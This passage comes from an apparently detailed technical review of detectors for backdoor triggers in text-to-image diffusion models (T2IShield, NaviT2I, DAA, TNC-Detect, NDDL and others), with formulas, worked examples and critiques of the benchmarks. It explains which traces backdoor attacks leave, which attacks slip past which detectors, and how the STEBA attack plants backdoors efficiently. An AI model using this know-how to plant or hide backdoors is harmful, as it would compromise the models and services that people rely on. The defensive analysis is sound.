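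The tests also seem to have been small. The paper describes 200 prompts for each target, half of them with triggers, but the reported percentages are consistent with about 50 requests per attack. If 25 of those were clean, one more false alarm would raise the false alarm rate by 4 percentage points. The researchers counted a triggered prompt as clean if the attack failed, and a vision-language model decided whether it had failed. This may favor a detector that uses the same kind of model. The paper's text also gives a false alarm rate below 5 percent for object replacement, but its results show 14.3 and 10.3 percent.

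A second round of tests with other targets gave similar averages. BlackMirror had an F1 of 88.5 and a false alarm rate of 11.0 percent, while UFID had an F1 of 58.7 and a false alarm rate of 58.6 percent. This time BlackMirror also outperformed UFID on VillanDiffusion, because UFID's false alarm rate there rose from zero to 66 percent. BlackMirror did worst on BadT2I's motorbike-to-bicycle attack, where it caught only 52 percent of the triggered requests. The language model may have treated "motorbike" and "bike" as synonyms, in which case MirrorMatch would have found nothing suspicious to verify.

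Li, Xu and colleagues did not test the kind of attack Mo and colleagues had in mind, in which one trigger has several targets. If a trigger turned a dog into either a cat or a zebra, neither animal would appear in all five images, but the dog would be missing from all of them, so BlackMirror should still flag the request. If the trigger added either a flag or a hat and changed nothing else, no single object would be consistently added or missing, and the request would probably go undetected.

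BlackMirror took 25.5 seconds per request on two RTX 3090 graphics processors, compared with 24.0 for UFID. False alarms are a bigger problem than speed. At an average false-alarm rate of 15 percent, a service would wrongly flag about 1,500 of every 10,000 clean requests, which is too many to block outright or check by hand. The timings and false-alarm rate come only from the paper that introduced BlackMirror. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (September 2026) compared its new detector with UFID but not BlackMirror.

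## Detecting triggered prompts from attention and neuron activity

A company that runs a text-to-image model on its own hardware can inspect the attention map for every word and the activation of every neuron as the model processes a prompt. Ordinary generation already produces this information, whereas UFID and BlackMirror have to generate extra images to test a request. T2IShield, the first detector to use it, assumes that a trigger has to overpower the other words in the prompt. Some attacks work this way, but others leave most of the prompt's effect intact, and later detectors look for subtler signs.

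### How a trigger changes the attention maps

*T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that RickRolling and VillanDiffusion disrupt the usual match between a word's attention map and its part of the picture. In one example, a prompt describing a blonde man with glasses near a beach contains VillanDiffusion's trigger word, "latte". The maps for "man", "glasses" and "beach" all take on the structure of the map for "latte". Wang and colleagues call this assimilation, and argue that the trigger must suppress the other words to produce its own target.

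This could happen if the text encoder gives every word nearly the same vector, because the keys in the attention formula, and therefore the maps, would also be nearly the same. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) reports such similar vectors in backdoored vision-language models, the family that includes CLIP. In a clean model, most of the attention goes to the marker at the start of the text. As the model learned the backdoor during training, attention moved from this marker to the trigger, and the word vectors became alike at almost the same pace. This explanation fits RickRolling, which alters the text encoder, better than attacks that leave the encoder unchanged.

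### T2IShield's two tests

T2IShield averages each token's attention map over 50 denoising steps. Its first test measures how far these maps are from their common average:

F = (1/L) · Σ ‖M_i − M̄‖

Here M_i is the map for token i, M̄ is the average of the maps, and L is the number of tokens. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared values. Similar maps give a low F, and T2IShield flags a prompt if F is below 2.5.

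Suppose an image has only four places and a prompt has three words. The table lists each word's attention weights at the four places.

| Word | Clean prompt | Triggered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First (the trigger, if there is one) | 0.6, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| Second | 0, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 |
| Third | 0, 0, 0.6, 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 |

In the clean prompt, the average map is (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0). The first word differs from it by (0.4, −0.2, −0.2, 0), which has a norm of 0.49. The other two words have the same norm, so F is 0.49. In the triggered prompt, the average map is (0.2, 0.2, 0, 0), the three norms are 0.28, 0.14 and 0.14, and F is 0.19. (The cutoff of 2.5 applies to full-size maps, so it doesn't carry over to this example.)

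F would be zero if the three triggered maps were identical. It is higher here because the words attend to the same places with different strengths. Wang and colleagues saw that RickRolling's triggers make the maps alike in both shape and strength, while VillanDiffusion's leave the strengths uneven. This makes VillanDiffusion's prompts harder to tell from clean ones.

The second test looks at which places gain and lose attention together. It flattens each map into a list of numbers, compresses the list to 20 values, s_i, and computes the covariance matrix

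C = 1/(L−1) · Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_i − s̄)ᵀ

where s̄ is the average of the lists. In the example, without the compression, the covariance between the first two places is −0.06 for the clean prompt, because a word that attends to one place ignores the other. For the triggered prompt it is +0.03, because words that attend more to the first place also attend more to the second. The uneven strengths no longer hide the shared shape.

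T2IShield then takes the logarithm of the matrix, which makes ordinary distances between such matrices meaningful. Next, it applies linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the entries that best separates two groups of examples. Wang and colleagues trained it on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts, then tested it on the same number of new prompts with different triggers and targets.

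| Attack | Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | Frobenius norm | 92.5% | 97.8% | 95.0 |
| RickRolling | Covariance | 96.6% | 85.8% | 90.8 |
| VillanDiffusion | Frobenius norm | 66.1% | 95.8% | 78.0 |
| VillanDiffusion | Covariance | 80.2% | 95.0% | 86.9 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of triggered prompts that the test catches. Assuming each attack's test prompts were half clean and half triggered, the norm test flagged about 49 percent of clean prompts on the VillanDiffusion models, and the covariance test flagged about 23 percent. T2IShield therefore searches for the trigger word after an alarm, and this search can also clear the prompt.

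The tests add little time to image generation. On an RTX 3080 graphics processor, generating an image took 14.0 seconds, the norm test added 0.009 seconds and the covariance test added 0.036 seconds. Both tests need white-box access to the attention layers. The covariance test also needs triggered prompts for training, so the defender must already have backdoored models. Wang and colleagues changed the triggers and targets between training and testing but used the same two attacks in both, both of which replace the whole image.

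### Attacks that leave the other words alone

*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of diffusion backdoors, includes the same kind of attention maps for more attacks. The maps showed clear assimilation when VillanDiffusion produced a fixed image, but when EvilEdit replaced a dog with a cat, each word still had a distinct map. Lin and colleagues suggest that replacing one object has little influence on the rest of the description.

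They also used GPT-4o to judge how much of the rest of the prompt appeared in the triggered images. In the dog-to-cat attack, RickRolling preserved only 5.5 percent of the other details, while EvilEdit preserved 85 percent. EvilEdit produced a cat only 61 percent of the time, so some of its images kept their details because the attack failed, but the gap is too large for those failures to explain all of it.

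This suggests that not every trigger has to dominate the prompt. Lin and colleagues suggest using attention maps in finer detail, for example to notice that the map for "dog" now lies on a cat. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, by the T2IShield researchers, instead tracks attention over time.

### Checking what each word does to the objects

*Fine-grained Prompt Screening* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) also found no assimilation in EvilEdit or the personalization attack. Its detector, GrainPS, relies on the weaker assumption that the trigger distorts the meaning of at least one object word. For example, the keys and values for "beautiful cat" are close to those for "cat" in a clean model, but far from them in a model where EvilEdit has made "beautiful cat" a trigger.

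GrainPS uses a grammar tool to find the object words in a prompt, then pairs every word with each of them. For each pair, it computes the keys and values of the two-word phrase and of the object word alone in every cross-attention layer. It then measures the cosine similarity between the phrase and the object word in each layer. Sim_CA is the average over the layers.

Some harmless words also change an object a great deal. A motorcycle store is very different from a store in general, so that pair has a low similarity even in a clean model. GrainPS corrects for this with BERT, a separate language model that the attacker has not touched. The semantics alignment score is

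SA = Sim_CA − Sim_BERT

where Sim_BERT is the similarity between phrase and object according to BERT. Suppose "motorcycle store" and "store" have a similarity of 0.5 in the image generator and 0.6 in BERT. The score is −0.1, which is unremarkable. If "beautiful cat" and "cat" have a similarity of 0.5 in the generator but 0.95 in BERT, the score is −0.45, and something other than ordinary meaning has probably moved the cat.

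A pair is suspicious if its score is below −0.29. Xu and colleagues set this threshold by scoring the pairs in 1,000 clean prompts and averaging the lowest 5 percent. Using only ten prompts gave almost the same value. GrainPS adds up the suspicious pairs for each word, counting a pair twice if its words are next to each other, and compares the total with a limit of 2. According to the paper, the total must exceed the limit, but a single neighboring pair such as "beautiful cat" gives a total of exactly 2, so the rule in practice is presumably 2 or more. The word that reaches the limit is the suspected trigger.

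Xu and colleagues tested GrainPS on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with six backdoored models for each of four attacks. They used 300 clean and 300 triggered prompts per model and reran T2IShield on the same prompts.

| Attack | F1, T2IShield | F1, GrainPS | Precision, GrainPS | Recall, GrainPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | 87.7 | 96.7 | 99.1% | 94.5% |
| VillanDiffusion | 73.7 | 93.1 | 94.2% | 92.0% |
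| Personalization | 20.4 | 88.4 | 91.0% | 86.9% |
| EvilEdit | 36.0 | 86.9 | 84.0% | 90.6% |

T2IShield caught only 15 percent of the personalization prompts and 33 percent of the EvilEdit prompts, as expected if those attacks cause no assimilation. GrainPS did well on all four attacks, though judging by its precision on EvilEdit, it flagged roughly 17 percent of clean prompts in that test. In the researchers' tests, removing the BERT correction lowered GrainPS's F1 on EvilEdit by about 4 points.

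GrainPS needs white-box access to the text encoder and the cross-attention matrices, but it doesn't need any triggered prompts. Xu and colleagues report that it takes 11.8 seconds per prompt, compared with 13.1 for T2IShield. This figure may include generating the image, since encoding short phrases and comparing vectors should take less time. They did not test GrainPS on BadT2I, whose patch and style versions need not distort any object word.

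### Masking one word at a time

NaviT2I, called NaviDet in early versions of the paper, also drops the assumption about objects. In *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (2025), Zhai, Li and colleagues began by replacing one word of a prompt with a blank padding token and measuring how much the share of strongly active neurons changed.

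Masking an ordinary word in a triggered prompt barely changed the activity for RickRolling and VillanDiffusion, where the trigger dominated, but did change it for BadT2I and EvilEdit, where the trigger was not dominant. In all four attacks, masking the trigger changed the activity more than masking an ordinary word did, and the difference appeared in the first denoising steps.

Zhai and colleagues offer a theorem about why the early steps matter. For a perfectly trained model, the difference between the noise it predicts for two prompts is at most proportional to

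(1/α) · exp(−1/(2σ_t²))

where σ_t is the amount of noise left at timestep t and α is a constant that excludes prompts that fit an image with certainty or not at all. The exponential factor is 0.61 when σ_t is 1, 0.14 when it is 0.5 and less than 0.000004 when it is 0.2. Once most of the noise has gone, the half-finished picture determines what comes next, and the prompt hardly matters.

The theorem limits how large late differences can be but does not guarantee large early ones. It also applies to the network's final output, while NaviT2I measures activity in its internal layers. In a second, more direct experiment, Zhai and colleagues switched between a clean and a triggered prompt partway through a 50-step generation. The finished image followed whichever prompt came first, even when the second prompt was used for more steps.

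In BackdoorDM, by contrast, Lin and colleagues found that for one personalization backdoor, the differences in neuron activity between triggered and clean prompts became clearer as generation went on. Both findings can be true, because Lin and colleagues compared the strength of activations between whole prompts, while Zhai and colleagues masked single words.

NaviT2I masks each word in turn, skipping common ones such as "a" and "on", and runs only the first denoising step, always from the same starting noise. It computes the average absolute change in each layer's activations and adds up the layers to get δ. In convolutional layers, it first averages each channel over the image. The value for word k is

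V_k = δ(c, c_k) / ‖E(c) − E(c_k)‖

where c is the full prompt, c_k is the prompt with word k masked, and E is the text encoder. The denominator measures how far the masking moved the prompt's vectors, so a word does not look suspicious just because it carries a lot of meaning. The prompt's score is the highest V_k divided by the average of the ordinary values, which leaves out the top quarter.

Suppose a prompt has six words with values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0. The top quarter rule removes 1.2 and 5.0, the other four average 1.0, and the score is 5. If the last word had a value of 1.2 instead, the score would be 1.2. NaviT2I flags prompts that score more than 1.2 standard deviations above the average for clean prompts. If the scores of clean prompts are normally distributed, about 12 percent of clean prompts will exceed this threshold.

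Zhai and colleagues tested eight backdoors on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. The last column shows the share of all prompts that NaviT2I classified correctly. Guessing would get 50 percent.

| Attack | AUROC, T2IShield norm | AUROC, T2IShield covariance | AUROC, NaviT2I | Accuracy, NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling, whole prompt | 0.954 | 0.941 | 0.999 | 91.2% |
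| RickRolling, style | 0.503 | 0.802 | 0.998 | 91.8% |
| BadT2I patch, invisible character | 0.512 | 0.621 | 0.970 | 91.4% |
| BadT2I patch, sentence | 0.487 | 0.707 | 0.897 | 79.2% |
| VillanDiffusion, "kitty" | 0.848 | 0.926 | 0.989 | 94.5% |
| VillanDiffusion, "mignneko" | 0.850 | 0.980 | 0.999 | 98.9% |
| Personalization | 0.630 | 0.685 | 0.998 | 95.6% |
| EvilEdit | 0.512 | 0.578 | 0.855 | 71.7% |

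T2IShield's norm test performs close to chance on four of the five attacks that change only part of the picture or its style. NaviT2I's detection performance drops much less on these attacks. Masking one word can also expose a multi-word trigger, because such triggers usually work only when all the words are present. NaviT2I's weakest results are for the sentence trigger and EvilEdit.

NaviT2I was also the only one of these detectors to work well on a newer generator. Zhai and colleagues planted RickRolling backdoors in the transformer-based Stable Diffusion 3.5. NaviT2I had an AUROC of 0.999 when the trigger replaced the whole prompt and 0.828 when it changed one attribute. T2IShield could not run because it reads attention maps from a U-Net, which Stable Diffusion 3.5 lacks.

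On an RTX 3090, NaviT2I took 1.24 seconds per prompt and T2IShield about 7.5. An average MS-COCO caption has six words to mask, so NaviT2I runs the denoising network about seven times. These timings overstate NaviT2I's advantage because T2IShield's time is nearly all image generation, which the service has to do anyway for a clean prompt, while NaviT2I's 1.24 seconds are added to generation time. NaviT2I saves time only on prompts it rejects. It requires white-box access and some clean prompts to set the threshold.

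### Scaling attention and measuring the response

A trigger need not be a word at all. The attack IBA uses the grammatical structure of a sentence, so no single word stands out when a detector masks it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, published in April, proposed a detector called SET that disturbs the whole attention calculation instead. It multiplies the attention scores by a factor λ before the softmax:

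R^λ = softmax(λ · QKᵀ/√d) · V

A factor above 1 concentrates attention on the strongest words, and a factor below 1 spreads it out. SET records the mean squared difference between R^λ and the normal response, R^1.

A case with two words shows what this measures. If their scores are a and b, their attention weights are p_1 and p_2, and their values are v_1 and v_2, the response near λ = 1 changes at the rate

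p_1 · p_2 · (a − b) · (v_1 − v_2)

Let v_1 be 1 and v_2 be 0. In a clean prompt with a score gap of 2, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12 and the rate is 0.21. If a trigger widens the gap to 6, the first word already has nearly all the attention and the rate drops to 0.015. Larger changes in λ can also separate the two prompts. With λ = 7, the clean response moves by 0.12 and the triggered one by 0.002, but with λ = 0.2 they move by 0.28 and 0.23. Because some factors separate the prompts much better than others, SET uses five: 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20.

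In this example the triggered prompt responds less, but another attack could make it respond more. Li and colleagues prove that the average responses of clean and triggered prompts separate for values of λ near 1 if their sensitivities to scaling differ. Whether they differ has to be tested by experiment. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the proof covers only small changes, so it is of little help for factors as extreme as 20.

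For each prompt, SET combines measurements from several attention layers over the first five denoising steps into a list. A small network, trained on 1,000 clean prompts, turns each list into a point. Training pulls the points toward a fixed center and finds a radius that encloses most of them. SET flags any new prompt whose point falls outside that radius. The defender needs white-box access but no examples of triggered prompts.

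| Attack | AUROC, T2IShield covariance | AUROC, NaviT2I | AUROC, SET | Accuracy, SET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 97.9% |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.961 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 96.9% |
| BadT2I | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 99.3% |
| EvilEdit | 0.450 | 0.708 | 0.834 | 65.1% |
| IBA | 0.055 | 0.549 | 0.929 | 64.9% |

T2IShield's score of 0.055 on IBA is far worse than guessing, so triggered prompts nearly always looked less assimilated than clean ones. Reversing the test would catch them but miss RickRolling, so a defender would have to know that the attack was IBA. The covariance test's 0.998 on BadT2I is also hard to reconcile with the 0.621 and 0.707 that Zhai and colleagues measured. The test is trained on examples, so its results may depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

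SET separates IBA and EvilEdit prompts from clean ones better than the other two detectors, but its radius is badly placed for both attacks, and it classifies only about 65 percent of the prompts correctly. The EvilEdit test may also have been too easy, because the triggered prompts all mentioned cats while the clean ones were random captions. A detector could have scored higher just by recognizing the subject. Zhai and colleagues avoided this problem by also using clean prompts about cats.

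SET's sensitivity to its settings is a more serious problem. Its average AUROC was 0.951 with 1,000 clean training prompts, but 0.618 with 800 and 0.445 with 1,200. Li and colleagues describe 1,000 as the best balance they found empirically. They also scale the self-attention layers, which connect parts of the image to one another, and without this step the AUROC fell to 0.338. A defender with no triggered prompts to test on could not tell a good setting from one that does worse than guessing.

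Li and colleagues don't report how long their method takes per prompt. One normal pass and five scaled passes, with five denoising steps each, would require about 30 runs of the denoising network, roughly four times as many as NaviT2I needs for a typical caption.

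## Detecting triggered prompts from how generation changes over time

T2IShield averages each word's attention map over all 50 denoising steps, and NaviT2I measures neuron activity in the first step alone, so neither tracks how generation changes between steps. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, by the T2IShield researchers, argues that such static signs are too specific to the attacks that produce them. For example, EvilEdit, BadT2I and IBA, which the same group designed partly to suppress these signs, mostly avoid both assimilated attention maps and look-alike images. Since a diffusion model builds its image step by step, the researchers propose measuring how attention changes from one step to the next.

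### How fast attention to the end marker changes

The DAA detector tracks the attention map of the marker that CLIP places at the end of every prompt. This marker's vector summarizes the whole text. The researchers suggest that in a clean prompt, attention soon shifts from the marker to the important words, so the marker's map changes faster than the maps of the other tokens. With a trigger, attention spreads more slowly and the marker's map changes less than the others. They first saw this pattern in the RickRolling attack, averaging over 1,500 clean and 1,500 triggered prompts.

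The simpler version of the detector, DAA-I, computes

DAA-I = Σ_j ( ‖M_end^(j+1) − M_end^j‖ − average of ‖M_i^(j+1) − M_i^j‖ over the other tokens )

where M_i^j is the attention map of token i at step j, counted from the start of generation, and the bars stand for the Frobenius norm. The sum covers steps 3, 4 and 5. DAA-I flags a prompt if the result is 0.00048 or less.

Suppose the other tokens' maps change by 0.015, 0.013 and 0.011 on average in those three steps. If the end marker's map changes by 0.020, 0.016 and 0.012, the differences sum to +0.009 and the prompt passes. If it changes by 0.010, 0.009 and 0.008, they sum to −0.012 and DAA-I flags the prompt.

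The second version, DAA-S, also accounts for the influence of the maps on one another. It treats the maps as points in a network, with stronger links between maps that are more alike, and gives each one a state that evolves according to

dX/dt = F·X + c·A·X

Here X lists the states, F pulls each state back toward zero, A contains the links between maps, and c sets how strongly linked maps affect each other. DAA-S then compares the end marker's change in state with the average change for the other tokens. The researchers prove that the states always settle, but the proof applies equally to clean and triggered prompts, so it gives no reason to expect the two to differ.

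They tested both versions on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six backdoors for each of five attacks. They set the thresholds using prompts from four of the six backdoors and tested them on prompts from the other two. They made the clean prompts by removing the trigger from the triggered prompts, so both sets had the same subjects.

| Attack | AUROC, T2IShield norm | AUROC, UFID | AUROC, DAA-I | AUROC, DAA-S | F1, DAA-S |
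|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.981 | 0.998 | 99.0 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.889 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 96.5 |
| EvilEdit | 0.571 | 0.531 | 0.781 | 0.802 | 74.8 |
| IBA | 0.941 | 0.656 | 0.951 | 0.975 | 66.7 |
| BadT2I | 0.599 | 0.701 | 0.604 | 0.613 | 60.5 |
| Average | 0.800 | 0.773 | 0.862 | 0.877 | 79.5 |

DAA-S has an average F1 of 79.5, nearly double the 41.5 of T2IShield's norm test, but much of this gap comes from how the thresholds were set. On IBA, the norm test had an AUROC of 0.941 but an F1 of only 0.7 out of 100, because its standard cutoff missed almost every triggered prompt. DAA's thresholds were set using examples of the same five attacks it was tested on. The improvement in average AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is smaller, from 0.800 to 0.877.

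DAA's clearest gain is on EvilEdit. On BadT2I it does little better than guessing, and UFID beats it without access to the model's internal activity. Evidently BadT2I can change an object without slowing the end marker's attention, so even a detector that follows generation over time can miss attacks that don't leave the sign it relies on.

DAA-S also needs careful tuning. Its F1 on the training prompts was 83.5 when it started at step 1 and spanned five steps, but only 0.03 when it started at step 3 with the same span. When the researchers trained DAA-S on a single attack, it transferred well from RickRolling or VillanDiffusion, with an average AUROC of 0.90, but training on any of the other three attacks gave worse results than DAA-I.

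DAA finishes its check after about six of the 50 steps because the early steps are the most informative. The check took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per prompt on an RTX 4090, compared with 3.2 seconds for T2IShield and 47 seconds for UFID with 15 variants. Like T2IShield, DAA requires white-box access to the attention layers, and setting its thresholds requires triggered prompts from known backdoors.

### Comparing neighboring noise predictions

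TNC-Detect, a detector introduced in February 2026, ignores attention and looks at the network's output. TNC stands for temporal noise consistency, the tendency of noise predictions at adjacent timesteps to agree. The detector measures the disagreement as

TNC_t = mean squared difference between ε̂_t and ε̂_(t−1)

where ε̂_t is the noise that the network predicts at timestep t. On clean prompts, this value follows a fairly stable course. A trigger disturbs it at certain timesteps, which differ from attack to attack.

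The defender first records the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of the disagreement at each timestep, using 500 clean prompts. TNC-Detect flags a new prompt if its disagreement exceeds

τ_t = μ_t + k_t·σ_t

at any timestep it checks. It checks the first 60 percent of the denoising process, about 30 timesteps in a 50-step generation. So many checks create a problem for a fixed cutoff. If the values followed a bell curve and were independent, a cutoff of three standard deviations would flag about 4 percent of clean prompts. A cutoff of six would nearly eliminate false alarms, but it would also miss disturbances at the early timesteps, where clean prompts vary most.

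TNC-Detect raises k_t from 2.5 where σ_t is largest to 6 where it is smallest. If σ_t falls from 0.010 to 0.002 over the checked period, the permitted distance above the mean falls from 0.025 to 0.012. A constant k of 2.5 would reduce it to 0.005, which is small enough for ordinary fluctuations to cause false alarms.

The test requires what its designers call gray-box access, meaning that an outside auditor needs a log of the predicted noise at each timestep but not the weights, attention maps or neuron activity. A company could therefore have its model audited without handing it over, if it is willing to record and share these logs. An ordinary customer, who receives only the finished image, could not run the test. The auditor must also know the guidance strength, because it changes the size of the predictions. Detection got much worse when the baseline was recorded at one strength and the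 prompt was run at another.

The designers compared TNC-Detect with NaviT2I on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Attack | AUROC, NaviT2I | AUROC, TNC-Detect | Accuracy, TNC-Detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I patch, invisible character | 0.954 | 0.967 | 93.8% |
| BadT2I patch, sentence | 0.858 | 0.958 | 91.2% |
| EvilEdit | 0.748 | 0.804 | 74.4% |
| VillanDiffusion | 1.000 | 1.000 | 96.2% |
| Personalization | 0.658 | 0.813 | 74.9% |

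The personalization result is a reason to monitor more than one step. This backdoor hardly changed the early noise predictions, and its effects became clear only midway through generation or later, after NaviT2I had finished measuring. This fits what Lin and colleagues observed in a personalization backdoor. However, NaviT2I had an AUROC of 0.998 on a personalization attack in its designers' own tests, so not every backdoor of this kind acts late.

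The EvilEdit and personalization tests may also overstate TNC-Detect's accuracy. All the triggered prompts were about dogs. The EvilEdit test deliberately excluded dogs from its clean prompts, and the personalization test followed the same design. Some of the difference in noise predictions between triggered and clean prompts could therefore come from the subject rather than the trigger. The BadT2I results are more convincing because that test used ordinary captions with and without a trigger.

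TNC-Detect adds almost no computation because it uses noise predictions the service already produces. In the designers' tests, detection took an average of 8.3 denoising steps. Accuracy stayed between 91 and 97 percent when they changed the sampler or used from 20 to 500 steps. The detector also records which timesteps were abnormal, and a separate repair method uses those timesteps.

### Patterns in the weights and the timesteps

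In *STEDiff*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied timing from the attacker's side. They found that planting a backdoor depends on only a limited set of timesteps, so training on all of them wastes effort. They also found that backdoor training makes gradients accumulate abnormally in part of the network, an effect they call enrichment. Their attack, STEBA, uses both findings to plant a backdoor up to 15 times faster, with 82 percent less GPU memory.

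Their detector, STEDF, detects the same traces by modeling both enrichment in the weights and anisotropy across timesteps (unevenness in the backdoor's effect from one timestep to another). Pan and colleagues report a detection rate of up to 99.8 percent.

The meaning of this rate depends on whether STEDF classifies models or prompts. A model's weights are the same for every prompt, so enrichment can help show that a model contains a backdoor but cannot by itself show which prompts trigger it. Differences across timesteps depend on the prompt, so they could help identify those prompts. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* describes STEDF as a way to distinguish malicious models from benign ones, but reports its accuracy on individual prompts without explaining how it classified each one. The description and the use of weights both suggest model-level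 detection, so the prompt-level scores presumably come from an adaptation of the method.

### Learning what normal generation looks like

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics* argues that every earlier detector relies on some abnormality that known backdoors cause, and that a new attack may not cause it. Its own detector, NDDL, goes furthest in avoiding such specific signs. It uses a network trained to predict how generation proceeds on clean prompts, and treats any large prediction error as suspicious. The defender needs white-box access and a set of clean prompts, but no triggered ones.

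Detecting triggers this way requires clean generation to be predictable. The researchers measured how much the attention, the latent and the predicted noise changed between consecutive steps for 1,000 clean prompts. For each measurement, the pattern of change was similar across prompts, whatever they described. They then compared 500 clean prompts with copies containing a trigger, and the patterns differed for every attack. That comparison doesn't show how much adding a harmless word would have changed the patterns.

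NDDL summarizes each denoising step in a short list of numbers, r_t, drawn from three places:

- **Attention.** From the first cross-attention layer, it records how widely attention spreads over the words, how complex the maps are, how much attention each token gets, and how much the layer's parallel attention heads disagree.
- **Latent.** For each channel, it records the overall size of the values, their change since the previous step, how sharply that change itself changed, and the energy in low, middle and high spatial frequencies.
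- **Predicted noise.** It records the size, variance, frequency energy and change since the previous step, again for each channel.

This summary reduces the latent in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has four channels and 16,384 values at the standard image size, to 24 values. NDDL uses clean prompts to put all the numbers on a common scale, and divides each group by the square root of its length so that the longest group does not dominate.

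A small network, G, then receives the current summary and the timestep and predicts the change to the next summary:

r̂_(t+1) = r_t + G(r_t, t)

The prediction error E_t is the average squared difference between this prediction and the actual next summary. NDDL divides part of the denoising process into five-step windows, averages the error within each window, and uses the highest average as the prompt's score.

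A trigger may disturb only a few steps, so averaging the error over a short window can reveal it better than averaging over the whole process. Suppose the error is 0.1 at 45 steps and 0.5 at five consecutive steps. The average over all 50 is 0.14, but a window covering just the disturbed steps scores 0.5. In the researchers' tests, a short window worked better than a single step, but performance declined as the window grew toward the full process. The alarm threshold is the average score of clean prompts plus a chosen number of standard deviations. NDDL can also suggest which words caused the alarm by replacing the prompt's words one at a time.

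### How small a disturbance can be

The researchers offer a bound on what prediction errors can reveal. Let F_t be the true rule that carries one clean summary to the next, and suppose a trigger adds a disturbance δ_t at each step. The trained network only approximates F_t, with an error of at most η_t. The length of the prediction error, R, then satisfies

R ≤ η for a clean prompt

R ≥ ‖δ‖ − η for a triggered prompt

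The second line follows from the triangle inequality. The network's own error can point opposite to the disturbance, but it can cancel at most η of it.

The two ranges are certain not to overlap only if ‖δ‖ − η is greater than η, meaning the disturbance is more than twice the normal prediction error. If η is 0.2, a disturbance of 0.5 leaves an error of at least 0.3, which is more than any clean prompt can have. A disturbance of 0.3 can leave an error as low as 0.1, which would look normal, or as high as 0.5, so a smaller disturbance can go undetected but will not always do so.

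NDDL can lower this limit by predicting clean generation better, but probably not to zero, because 24 numbers cannot capture everything about a latent. Two prompts can therefore have the same summary at one step and different summaries at the next. The bound also assumes that the network is as accurate on summaries from triggered prompts as on those from clean prompts. It was trained only on clean prompts, so its errors on triggered ones could exceed η, and the guarantee would then fail. Those errors might equally raise the score and help detection.

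A second result concerns how a disturbance carries over to later steps. If e_t is the distance between the triggered and clean summaries, and L_t limits how much the normal rule can stretch a difference, then

e_(t+1) ≤ L_t·e_t + ‖δ_t‖

With a disturbance of 0.1 at every step and L_t at 1.1, the distance can reach 0.1 after one step, 0.21 after two and 0.33 after three. The researchers take this growth as a reason to examine the whole course of generation. But the inequality gives only the largest possible distance, and when L_t is below 1, the effect of an early disturbance fades.

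### NDDL's results against earlier detectors

The main comparison used Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each attack, it used 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts drawn from DiffusionDB, a large collection of user-written prompts for image generators. The table shows the share of prompts each detector classified correctly.

| Attack | UFID | T2IShield | NaviT2I | STEDF | NDDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
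| BadT2I | 71.5% | 84.8% | 96.3% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| EvilEdit | 62.5% | 85.3% | 94.8% | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| MasqLoRA | 68.1% | 81.3% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| RickRolling | 62.0% | 85.5% | 88.0% | 96.2% | 98.2% |
| STEBA | 52.7% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 89.3% | 96.8% |

NDDL came first on every attack except BadT2I, where STEDF was 0.3 points ahead. The two were within about 2 points on four of the five attacks, so NDDL's advantage comes mainly from the fifth, STEBA. STEDF's designers also built STEBA, but STEDF did worst on it, perhaps because STEBA leaves less of the enrichment and unevenness that STEDF uses for detection.

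Some of the older detectors' figures are surprisingly high. T2IShield classified 85.3 percent of the EvilEdit prompts correctly here, though its AUROC on EvilEdit was 0.57 in the DAA tests. NaviT2I reached 94.8 percent, compared with 71.7 percent when its designers included clean prompts about cats. The EvilEdit test here may have been easier.

The AUROC figures that accompany the table are also odd because they never differ from the accuracy by more than about 1 percentage point. A detector that classifies 85 percent of prompts correctly would have an AUROC of about 0.93 if its scores for clean and triggered prompts followed two equally wide bell curves. The researchers may have calculated AUROC from the final yes-or-no decisions, in which case it doesn't measure how well the detector works at other thresholds.

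The researchers also removed parts of the summary to see how much each contributed, using BadT2I.

| Parts of the summary used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predicted noise | 58.7% |
| Latent | 59.5% |
| Attention | 63.5% |
| Latent and noise | 73.6% |
| Attention and noise | 84.5% |
| Attention and latent | 89.8% |
| All three | 99.0% |

No single part works well alone. The researchers conclude that the three hold complementary information, but combining independent evidence would not raise accuracy so much. If the scores were normally distributed and the parts independent, combining accuracies of 58.7, 59.5 and 63.5 percent would give only about 68 percent. A more likely explanation is that the parts help predict one another. Given the attention and the latent, the network can forecast the next noise prediction more accurately, which lowers η and makes smaller disturbances detectable.

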